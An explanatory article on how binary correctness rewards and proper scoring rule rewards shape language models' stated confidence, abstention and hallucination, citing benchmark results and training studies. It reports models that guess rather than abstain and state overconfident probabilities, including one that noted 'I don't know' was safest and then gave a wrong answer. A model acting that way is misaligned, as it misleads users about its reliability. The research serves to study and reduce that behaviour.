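# Proper scoring rule rewards and binary correctness rewards for training language model confidence

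## The basics of stated confidence, scoring rules and reinforcement learning

Binary correctness rewards and proper scoring rule rewards are two ways to reward a language model for its answers during training. A binary correctness reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, including when the model refuses to answer. A proper scoring rule reward also depends on a probability that the model writes next to its answer, such as "confidence: 70%", and tends to be higher when that probability is high for a correct answer or low for a wrong one. Developers have used binary rewards to train most models that reason through mathematics and programming problems. However, these rewards give a model no reason to report doubt, and users who cannot check an answer have little else to judge it by. Proper scoring rule rewards draw on a theory that meteorologists and statisticians began to develop around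 1950 for human forecasters.

### Learning from graded answers

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next and draws one according to those probabilities. A model given the same question eight times may therefore produce eight different lines of reasoning, some of which lead to different answers.

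Reinforcement learning uses that variety. The developer needs questions with known answers and a program that checks the model's answers against them. In each round, the model writes several responses to a question, the program grades them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make well-graded responses more likely and badly graded ones less likely. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) describe this as the standard approach for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. In one experiment, they trained a model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference text exactly.

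A common algorithm for the adjustment is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. Its main idea is to compare each response with the others that the model wrote to the same question. In the simplest form, which Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, use, the "advantage" of a response is its reward minus the average reward of its group:

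advantage of response i = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K) / K

Responses with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose two of eight responses are correct and the reward is binary. The average is 0.25, so each correct response has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. On an easier question, where six of the eight succeed, a correct response has only +0.25 and a wrong one −0.75. If all eight get the same grade, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question in that round. (Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards; Turtel and colleagues chose a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves this step out.)

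The adjustment applies to the whole response. If the reward does not depend on the confidence stated in a response, that confidence becomes more or less likely along with the answer it accompanies.

### Three different probabilities

Three numbers are easy to confuse because each looks like a measure of how sure the model is. Suppose a user asks what year a minor railway bridge opened. The model writes a paragraph of reasoning that narrows the date to a decade, settles on 1887, and ends with "1887, confidence 80%".

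The stated confidence, q, is the number on the page: 0.8.

The success probability, p, is the probability that a grader will mark this answer correct, given the information the model has. If the model gets about four in ten right on questions where it has similarly little information, p is 0.4. p can lie between 0 and 1 even though the bridge either opened in 1887 or did not. As Damani and colleagues explain in a footnote, the outcome is settled once the model has written its answer, but a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain about it. A good estimate of p also has to allow for how the answer is graded, since exact matching marks a true answer wrong if its spelling is unexpected.

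Another measure is the probability the model gave to the token or tokens "1887" as it wrote them. This may well be 0.99, because the model's reasoning had just concluded that the year was 1887. Damani and colleagues also measured this probability, averaging it over the tokens in the final answer, and found that it was a poor guide to accuracy. They explain that the model usually settles on an answer during its reasoning, as it did here, which inflates the probability of the answer that follows.

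Training can affect all three. Improving the answers raises p, and a reward that depends on the stated number affects q. The probability of the words changes whenever the algorithm makes a response more or less likely, even if the response states no confidence.

### Calibration and discrimination

Stated confidence can be good in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often answers are correct. For example, when a well-calibrated model states 70% confidence, about 70% of those answers are correct. Discrimination is how well stated confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

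*Calibeating*, a paper on the evaluation of forecasters, gives a weather example in which two forecasters are perfectly calibrated but not equally useful. It rains on every odd day and stays dry on every even day. One forecaster announces a 100% chance of rain on odd days and 0% on even days, while the other announces 50% every day. The second is calibrated because it rains on half of the days, but only the first helps people decide when to carry an umbrella. A language model that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence is like the second forecaster.

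The opposite failure, in which forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones but give them the wrong probabilities, is at least as common. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 forecasts of rain. Rain was more frequent after higher forecasts, from 7% of cases in the lowest class to 50% in the highest, so the forecasts carried information. But the highest class covered forecasts of 80% to 100%, so those forecasts were too high.

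Papers on this topic often report two metrics, expected calibration error (ECE) and the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). To compute ECE, an evaluator sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

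Damani and colleagues' results for token probabilities show why one needs both AUROC and ECE. On HotpotQA, token probabilities were the best of the compared methods for ranking answers, with an AUROC of 0.72, but they were badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.36.

Neither figure is a natural reward for a single response. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, so a single answer with a stated confidence of 70% is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated. GRPO requires a numerical reward for each response, which can be calculated with a scoring rule.

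### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule takes a stated probability and an outcome and returns a number. Let a be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and let S(q, a) be the reward for stating q when the outcome is a. If the success probability is p, the expected reward for stating q is

p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0).

The rule is proper if, whatever p is, no report has a higher expected reward than q = p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected reward. The difference matters because, as Border's lecture notes *Convexity and incentive design* point out, a rule that returns the same number for every report is trivially proper. Under such a rule, an honest report earns the same reward as any other. The binary correctness reward is proper in this trivial sense, since it does not depend on q.

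Many rules that look sensible are not proper. One example is the reward −|q − a|, which penalizes the distance between the report q and the outcome a. Its expected value is −p + (2p − 1)q. When p is above one half, this increases with q, so a forecaster who believes 70% does best by claiming 100%.

Squaring the distance repairs this. The Brier score is (q − a)², where lower is better, so as a reward it enters with a minus sign:

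Brier reward = −(q − a)²

The other rule in wide use is the log score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = a · ln q + (1 − a) · ln(1 − q)

Higher scores are better here, but the sign convention for both rules varies between papers. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, observe that most recent work treats scores as losses to minimize, whereas an influential older article treats them as gains. Readers therefore have to check the direction before comparing formulas from different papers.

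The proof that the Brier reward is strictly proper takes two lines:

expected reward = −p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²
= −(q − p)² − p(1 − p)

The last term does not contain q, and the term before it is zero at q = p and negative everywhere else. So the expected reward has a single peak, at the true probability p. For the log score, setting the derivative p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q) to zero also gives q = p.

With p = 0.7 the figures are as follows.

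| Report q | Brier reward if correct | Brier reward if wrong | Expected Brier reward | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 | −0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0 | −1 | −0.30 | −∞ |

If an answer has a 0.7 chance of being correct, stating a confidence of 1.0 gives the best possible Brier score seven times in ten, but the penalty in the other three cases makes it worse on average than stating 0.7. The extra expected loss is the square of the gap between the stated confidence and 0.7, which is 0.04 for stating 0.5, 0.09 for 1.0 and 0.0025 for 0.65. Under the log score, the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 1.0.

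Each reward in training depends on a single outcome, and no single outcome favours a confidence of 0.7. The Brier reward is higher the nearer q is to 1 if the answer is correct, and the nearer q is to 0 if it is wrong. The model learns the honest confidence from the combined effect of many questions that look alike to it. As q rises, the reward increases at a rate of 2(1 − q) for a correct answer and decreases at a rate of 2q for a wrong one. With seven correct answers for every three wrong ones, these effects cancel when 7(1 − q) = 3q, which gives q = 0.7. The model can therefore learn different confidences for different questions only as far as it can tell the questions apart.

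A geometric argument also explains why honest reporting is optimal, and it covers every proper rule. Plotted against p, an honest forecaster's expected Brier reward is the curve −p(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and sags in between. The tangent to this curve at q has height −(1 − q)² at p = 1, which is the reward for stating q when the answer is correct, and height −q² at p = 0, which is the reward when the answer is wrong. In between, its height at p is the expected reward of someone who believes p and states q. Because the curve is strictly convex (it sags throughout), the tangent lies below it except where they touch, so stating anything other than p lowers the expected reward. Any other strictly convex curve yields another strictly proper rule by the same construction. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) says there is roughly one proper rule for each such curve, and that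 these rules all reward honesty but differ in how strongly they reward the effort to become better informed. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) derives the Brier score from the same curve upside down, q(1 − q), because it treats the score as a loss.

### Where the rules came from

Weather forecasters attached rough probabilities to their forecasts as early as 1905, when W. E. Cooke did so in Western Australia. An American colleague, E. B. Garriott, objected that the public wanted unequivocal forecasts. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, was concerned that forecasters were "hedging" or "playing the system", because it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. His score summed the squared errors over all classes of outcome, so for rain or no rain it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern score. Waghmare and Ziegel credit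 him with showing that the quadratic rule encourages honest forecasts, but Border finds the argument hard to follow and credits Good, who treated the log score in 1952, with the first proof that a rule is strictly proper. Brier's text does state that a forecaster who must announce the same probabilities every time scores best by announcing the actual frequencies. This is the calculation above with a frequency in place of a belief, so Brier had the mathematics even if he did not state the general claim.

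In 1956, John McCarthy gave the first clear definition of propriety and characterized all proper scoring rules, though he didn't publish a proof. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (Hendrickson and Buehler, 1971) used convex analysis to generalize his result. In the same year, Savage made scoring rules part of the foundations of subjective probability, which treats probability as a person's degree of belief. The tangent construction for two outcomes is now often named after him. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) extended the theory to general probability spaces, and papers on language models usually cite the version published in 2007. By then, scoring rules had long been used outside meteorology. Today the forecasting site Good Judgment Open ranks its users by Brier score, and Metaculus by log score.

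### What the proof takes for granted

The two-line proof varies the report q while holding the probability p fixed, which assumes that the report does not affect the probability it describes. McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) quote his condition that neither the forecaster nor the person who pays for the forecast can influence the event, and note that most later work relies on it without comment.

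The assumption that a stated confidence does not affect the outcome seems safe for a graded question. In the format that Damani and colleagues use, the model gives its answer, analyses its uncertainty, and then states a confidence. The answer and the reference are already fixed by then, so writing 90% instead of 70% cannot change whether they match. The assumption fails when people act on the number in ways that change the outcome, as when a forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers onto other roads.

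The proof also assumes that the forecaster cares only about the expected score, a condition Border states at the outset. Reinforcement learning comes close to meeting this condition because the algorithm is designed to maximize expected reward, but only if no other part of the reward depends on the stated confidence.

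## How right-or-wrong rewards teach a model to guess

A binary correctness reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability p of being correct, its average reward is p for giving that answer and 0 for declining. Answering therefore has a higher average reward whenever p is above zero, even if p is one in a thousand.

GRPO reinforces responses that earn more than their group's average reward and discourages those that earn less. Suppose a model writes eight responses to a hard question: one correct guess, three wrong guesses and four abstentions. The average reward is 0.125, so the correct guess has an advantage of +0.875 and each of the other seven responses has an advantage of −0.125. The algorithm therefore discourages abstentions as much as wrong guesses. An abstention can never have a positive advantage, because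 its reward is 0 and the group's average cannot be below 0.

More generally, let g be the probability that the model answers the question at all. The average reward is then gp, and in a large group the expected advantages are:

answering: p − gp = p(1 − g)
abstaining: 0 − gp = −gp

If p is above zero, the first is positive and the second is negative until g reaches 1, when the model always answers. No part of the reward pushes the model toward abstaining. But both values shrink as p does, so the push toward answering is weak on questions where guesses almost never succeed, and a model may still abstain on some of them when training ends.

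### A test with a hundred questions

Suppose two models take the same test of 100 questions. Both can reliably answer the same 40 questions, and on each of the other 60 their best guess has a one in ten chance of being correct. The first model abstains on those 60 and finishes with 40 correct answers and no errors. The second guesses on all 60 and averages 46 correct answers and 54 errors.

The guesser is more accurate than the first model, 46% to 40%, but it is much worse for someone who has to rely on the answers, because more than half of its answers are false. The first model's answers are all true. Guessing adds nine errors for each extra correct answer.

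Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement from a language model. They showed that if a grader gives every response either 0 or 1, and always gives 0 for abstaining, then abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer. The proof assumes that at least one of a finite number of plausible answers is correct. At least one of those answers must then have a chance above zero of being correct, so giving it has a higher expected score than abstaining. A blind guess at someone's birthday, for example, has about a 1 in 365 chance of being correct. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and asked it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

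Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and two of the company's models provide a real example of the hundred-question test. SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web page that accompanied the paper, the older model o4-mini answered 24% of them correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The smaller GPT-5 model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors.

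The researchers repeated the comparison for a revised version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). They also ran both models after telling them that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure.

| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
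| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When told to guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate than o4-mini, so its lower accuracy in the first run came from abstaining, not from knowing less. Its guesses were about as poor as those in the invented test. Its correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its errors by 55.9, or nearly ten more errors for each extra correct answer. A score that counts only correct answers would hide those errors. We can't tell from this comparison why o4-mini guesses so much, because the two models differ in many ways besides their rewards.

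### Stated confidence without an incentive

Guessing would do little harm if the model labelled its guesses. If the second model in the hundred-question test had written "confidence: 10%" next to each of its 60 guesses, a reader could have ignored them and kept the 40 good answers. But the model gets the same reward for writing 10% as for writing 99%, because the binary reward does not depend on the stated confidence q. The reward therefore discourages abstention but cannot correct a model that starts out overconfident or becomes so.

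How would q change during training, if the reward does not depend on it? In a single round, the confidence written next to a correct answer becomes more likely, whatever it is. Over many rounds these effects tend to cancel, because the same correct answer sometimes comes with 60% and sometimes with 90%, and the algorithm reinforces each in proportion to how often the model writes it. This leaves chance and side effects. Training might favour an assertive style of reasoning because it leads to more correct answers, and a model that reasons assertively may then state higher numbers. (One step in standard GRPO, the division by the standard deviation, can add a push towards overconfidence of its own, which belongs with the details of training.)

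Calibration can also get worse while q stays the same. Suppose the guesser learned to state 95% confidence when it answered only the 40 questions it knew. Once it also guesses on the other 60, it will be right 46% of the time, so it will be overconfident if it still states 95%.

### How benchmarks grade "I don't know"

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and publish the results on leaderboards. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks prominent in mid-2025. Two of them, SWE-bench (programming) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields), have their own leaderboards. The rest came from HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combine existing tests.

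Nine of the ten benchmarks used binary grading and gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates responses to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a response that does not help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly invented answer. Language models also grade several of the other benchmarks, and Kalai and colleagues point out that these graders sometimes accept long but incorrect answers, which further rewards bluffing.

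Some tests do reward abstention, but they get less attention than the headline rankings. In one of the many tests outside the main HELM leaderboard, the model must say who probably planted a bomb, given only that a Christian and a Muslim ran from the scene. The listed correct answer is "I don't know."

The *Nature* paper also measured how much accuracy a developer would give up by reducing errors. The researchers had four leading models of early 2026 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if they judged that their two answers disagreed. The published scores imply that this check reduced the share of wrong answers by 10 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model. Accuracy also fell, by 3 to 13 points, because the check removed some correct answers. For Gemini 3 Pro, errors fell from about 28% to 9% and accuracy from 71% to 61%.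 A developer who cared only about accuracy would leave the check out. The researchers propose stating a penalty for errors in the question itself, which is one way to give credit for abstention.

### Does grading explain hallucination?

Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of false answers to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. They use the model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and they show that a calibrated model produces false statements at a rate of at least roughly twice the classifier's error rate. Facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, are impossible to classify unless they appeared in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays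 wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had made a similar argument without allowing for abstentions. In the next stage, post-training, developers turn the pretrained model into an assistant. The model could then learn to say "I don't know" about the birthdays, but Kalai and colleagues argue that binary scoring discourages this.

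One objection is that a benchmark score does not alter a model. Developers usually run benchmarks after training, and OpenAI concedes on its page that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The authors reply that developers use the scores to choose data, architectures and training algorithms, so the whole development process ends up optimizing for those scores. This is plausible, but the survey of ten benchmarks does not test it. The objection does not apply to a binary reward in reinforcement learning, because the algorithm maximizes the grade itself.

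The claim is harder to reconcile with developers' progress. The *Nature* paper acknowledges that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, and GPT-5-mini abstains on most of SimpleQA even though nine of the ten benchmarks would give it no credit for abstaining. Developers evidently have other reasons to discourage false answers, such as keeping their users. Binary benchmarks give them less incentive to do this but don't prevent it.

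Kalai and colleagues argue that more accurate models and web search will not eliminate guessing. Some questions have no discoverable answer, however large the model, and binary grading still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing useful. They also doubt that adding a few tests for hallucination would help, because these would be far outnumbered by tests that reward guessing.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that models often have the relevant facts but follow a more familiar association instead. In one of their tests, a model reads a description that fits two similar scientists, then a fact that rules one out, and has to name the other. Across 2,925 questions and eight model configurations, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37%. Many errors occurred even when the model correctly answered separate questions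 about the deciding facts. In another test, with 500 questions about everyday choices such as which object a task requires, four models had error rates between 3.6% and 36.4%.

These results are consistent with the argument about grading. Kalai and colleagues also describe errors that do not come from missing facts. For example, when they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. Their claim about grading concerns why a model gives a doubtful answer instead of abstaining, and Hu and colleagues' questions require the model to choose one of the options. But the results suggest a limit to what changing the reward can achieve at first. Credit for abstaining helps a model that has some sign it might be wrong. A model that follows a misleading association without any such sign would have to learn from its mistakes that such questions are risky.

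### What post-training does to calibration and abstention

Pretraining is a useful baseline because its standard objective, the log score of the model's prediction for each next token, is a strictly proper scoring rule. This objective rewards honest probabilities for tokens, and post-training methods that replace it remove that incentive.

GPT-4 showed an early sign of the effect. Kalai and colleagues reprint two charts from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that compare the model's answers to multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. The probabilities it gave to options A, B, C and D matched its accuracy well before this training and less well afterwards. In the report, both versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the exams tested, so the model hadn't become less capable. However, the rewards came from human feedback rather than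 from checking answers, and the charts show the probabilities of the letters, which are not the same as confidence the model states in writing.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral. The first was the pretrained model. The second was trained further on example conversations, which still uses the log score. The third also had direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour whichever of two responses people or another model preferred. The third version was significantly miscalibrated, and the first two were better calibrated. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that DPO had the worst calibration of the methods it compared. Both results fit the idea that calibration suffers when the objective stops being proper, but they are only indirect evidence about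 binary correctness rewards because DPO does not use one.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of correctness rewards. It combines 20 datasets, which together contain over 35,000 questions that have no definite answer because they leave out necessary information, rest on a false premise or concern something nobody knows. One example asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. A language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and in a check its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time. The main measure was recall, the share of these questions on which the tested model abstained.

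The most relevant comparison used Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Recall mostly rose during training on example conversations and during DPO. It then fell after the last stage, reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers to mathematics problems and following checkable instructions. Both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions showed this pattern. Because each stage starts from the model produced by the previous one, differences in size or pretraining cannot explain the fall. However, this is only one family of models, and the last stage changed the training questions as well as the reward.

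Kirichenko and colleagues' best-known figure, a 24% average drop in abstention after training for reasoning, is less direct evidence. The figure comes from comparing DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1 with the ordinary assistants their developers built them from. At this step, the developers trained the models to imitate reasoning written by other models and did not use reinforcement learning. The drop shows that a habit of always answering can pass from one model to another, or that reasoning data without unanswerable questions encourages the habit, or both. When the researchers raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 tokens to 4,096, its accuracy improved, but its abstention stayed the same on one dataset of incomplete mathematics problems and got worse on another.

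Kirichenko and colleagues found that the models expressed uncertainty more often in their reasoning than in their final responses. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem has no solution but still fail to abstain. Both findings are what we would expect if models can detect that something is wrong with a question but have never been rewarded for saying so.

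The same weakness appears in newer models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models from six families with ordinary assistants from the same families. The prompt warned that information might be missing and asked the model to abstain if so, but the gap between answering well and abstaining well was still larger in the reasoning models. All the reasoning models also abstained less reliably than people who took a similar test, although they needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing. The researchers attribute the gap to training for reasoning, but they did not separate the effect of the reward from that of the training data. The models they tested had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

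Unanswerable questions and hard questions call for different remedies. When a question has no answer, guessing and abstaining both earn 0, so the rewards don't directly favor guessing. A model guesses anyway because it learned to do so on questions that have answers. A developer could fix this while keeping the rewards at 1 and 0 by adding unanswerable questions to the training set and counting abstention as the correct response. The model would then learn to notice when a question leaves out information it needs, such as a dog's weight. But it would still have an incentive to guess a birthday it doesn't know, because that question has a correct answer and the guess might match it.

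### Where guessing does no harm

Binary rewards became standard because they are simple to set up and directly reward what most developers of reasoning models wanted, which was more correct answers. The developer needs only a program that checks whether an answer is correct, and does not have to decide how bad an error is compared with an abstention. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, s1.1 was more accurate on mathematics and science than the model it came from, even though it abstained less.

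Guessing during training also helps a model learn from questions it is unlikely to answer correctly. If the model abstains in all eight responses to a hard question, it learns nothing from it, whereas a single correct attempt gives the algorithm something to reinforce.

In some uses, a wrong guess does almost no harm after training either. When a model writes a formal mathematical proof, a proof checker rejects the failed attempts. If each attempt succeeds 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A model that abstained because 5% seemed too low would never find the proof. A thorough set of tests offers similar protection when a model writes a program. The dog's owner has no such checker and may find out that the dose was a guess only after giving it.

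## Giving credit for "I don't know"

A developer can remove the incentive to guess by making a wrong answer worse than an abstention. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −L, where L is a penalty that the developer chooses. If the model's best answer has success probability p, answering earns on average

p − L(1 − p) = (1 + L)p − L

while abstaining earns 0. Answering therefore pays better when p is above the confidence threshold

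t = L / (1 + L).

If L = 0, the threshold is 0 and the reward is the same as the binary correctness reward, under which every guess is worth making. If L = 1, the model should answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong. To get a threshold of t, a developer can set L = t / (1 − t).

Rewarding abstentions has the same effect as penalizing errors. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0. Answering then scores p on average and abstaining scores t, so the model should again answer when p is above t. Subtracting t from each reward and dividing by 1 − t gives the earlier rewards, which were 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong answer, where L = t / (1 − t). This conversion never changes which choice has the higher average reward.

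Here is how both versions treat a question on which the model's best answer has a success probability of 0.6.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Average for answering, if errors cost L and abstaining earns 0 | Average for answering, if errors cost nothing and abstaining earns t | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 (against 0) | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 (against 0.5) | Answer |
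| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | 0.6 (against 0.75) | Abstain |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | 0.6 (against 0.9) | Abstain |

Even a small penalty can change which model scores higher. In the hundred-question test, the cautious model had 40 correct answers and no errors, while the guesser averaged 46 correct answers and 54 errors. With a penalty of L = 1 per error, the cautious model scores 40 and the guesser −8. The two tie when 46 − 54L = 40, which gives L = 1/9 and a threshold of 0.1, the same as the success probability of the guesser's extra guesses.

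The penalty also changes what GRPO reinforces. In the earlier group of eight responses, with one correct guess, three wrong ones and four abstentions, the average reward with L = 1 is −0.25. Each abstention therefore has an advantage of +0.25, compared with −0.125 under the binary reward. More generally, let v = (1 + L)p − L be the average reward for answering, and let g again be the probability that the model answers. The expected advantages are v(1 − g) for answering and −gv for abstaining, so GRPO reinforces answering when p is above t and abstaining when p is below it. The model only has to learn which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, without calculating p.

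### Stating the penalty in the question

A model cannot adjust to a penalty it has no information about, so Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" evaluations, in which the prompt states how the answer will be scored. For L = 3, for example, the prompt might state that abstaining earns 75% credit. Students are used to such instructions, and guess more or less freely depending on how an exam scores wrong answers.

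In their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues added such instructions to every SimpleQA question, with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. They applied the check described earlier, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges that the answers disagree, to the four leading models. The check had lowered every model's accuracy when no rubric was stated, but it improved every score when the question included one.

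| Model | L = 0 | L = 0, with check | L = 1 | L = 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The gains at L = 0, unlike the others, come from having the model pick the better of its two answers, which the researchers did because abstaining is pointless there. At L = 1, the gains come from the model withholding answers that would have been wrong.

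Stating the rubric in the prompt also raised scores without the check. Under the L = 1 penalty, GPT-5 scored 0.05 and Grok 4 scored 0.02 when the prompt didn't mention the penalty, and 0.18 and 0.22 when it did. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose.

The models did not abstain enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at L = 3 and L = 9, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were correct at L = 3, and fewer than 90% at L = 9. The models had been told these thresholds but still overestimated their chances of being correct.

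Older models hardly reacted to stated penalties. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, with stated penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 for a wrong answer. On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model ever abstained, although error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. The models also rarely abstained on grade-school mathematics. In one case with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 identified a necessary fact missing from a question about two salaries and wrote in its reasoning that "I don't know" was the safest reply, but still gave a wrong figure. The penalties had some effect on very hard science questions, where GPT-4o abstained on 5% with no stated penalty and on 21% with a penalty of 100.

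Kalai and colleagues accept that people seldom attach a scoring rule to their questions, which is an obvious weakness of open rubrics. A model could learn to be careful when a prompt mentions penalties and keep guessing when it doesn't. They suggest that tests with hidden penalties suited to each question could measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be, but someone would have to decide how serious each error is.

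### Error penalties on leaderboards

Almost all headline rankings in mid-2025 ignored the difference between an error and an abstention, but some newer measures distinguish the two. Kalai and colleagues cite the "net score" in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), which adds 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, uses the same scoring in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge introduced in November 2025.

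This scoring reverses the comparison between the two OpenAI models in the last section. o4-mini was more accurate when asked only the SimpleQA questions, but subtracting errors gives it a score of −56.2, compared with −4.8 for GPT-5-mini. Even GPT-5-mini, the more cautious model, would have scored slightly higher by abstaining on every question.

Both measures fix L at 1, so they reward any guess that is more likely right than wrong. This is better than rewarding every guess, but a threshold of 0.5 is far too low for a question about a drug dose. SimpleQA's graders already record abstentions separately, yet developers often report only its accuracy, which Kalai and colleagues say was not the intended use. They would prefer to add open rubrics to the benchmarks that developers already compete on.

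### Training with three rewards

Leaderboards affect models only through developers' choices, but developers can also use the three rewards directly in reinforcement learning. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this with L = 1, training Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions with accompanying web documents. A language model graded the answers.

Before training, Llama answered 49% of the CRAG test questions correctly and 44% incorrectly. After training with a binary reward, it answered 60.3% correctly and 39.5% incorrectly, and almost never abstained. With the three-valued reward, it answered 56.6% correctly and 19.4% incorrectly, and abstained on 24%. Accuracy was therefore 3.7 points lower than with the binary reward, but the error rate was 20.1 points lower, a reduction of more than five errors for each correct answer lost. On a subset of questions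 that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-valued reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the one trained with the binary reward was wrong nearly every time.

The behavior carried over to other question sets. Across CRAG and three sets left out of training, errors averaged 18.8% with the three-valued reward and 47.7% with the binary one. Accuracy averaged 44.4% with the three-valued reward and 52.2% with the binary one, a larger gap than on CRAG alone.

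Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for abstaining, while keeping 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error. If the reward for abstaining is r, answering is better when its expected reward, 2p − 1, is above r, so the threshold for p is (1 + r)/2. The last column below applies L = 3 to their results.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
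|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
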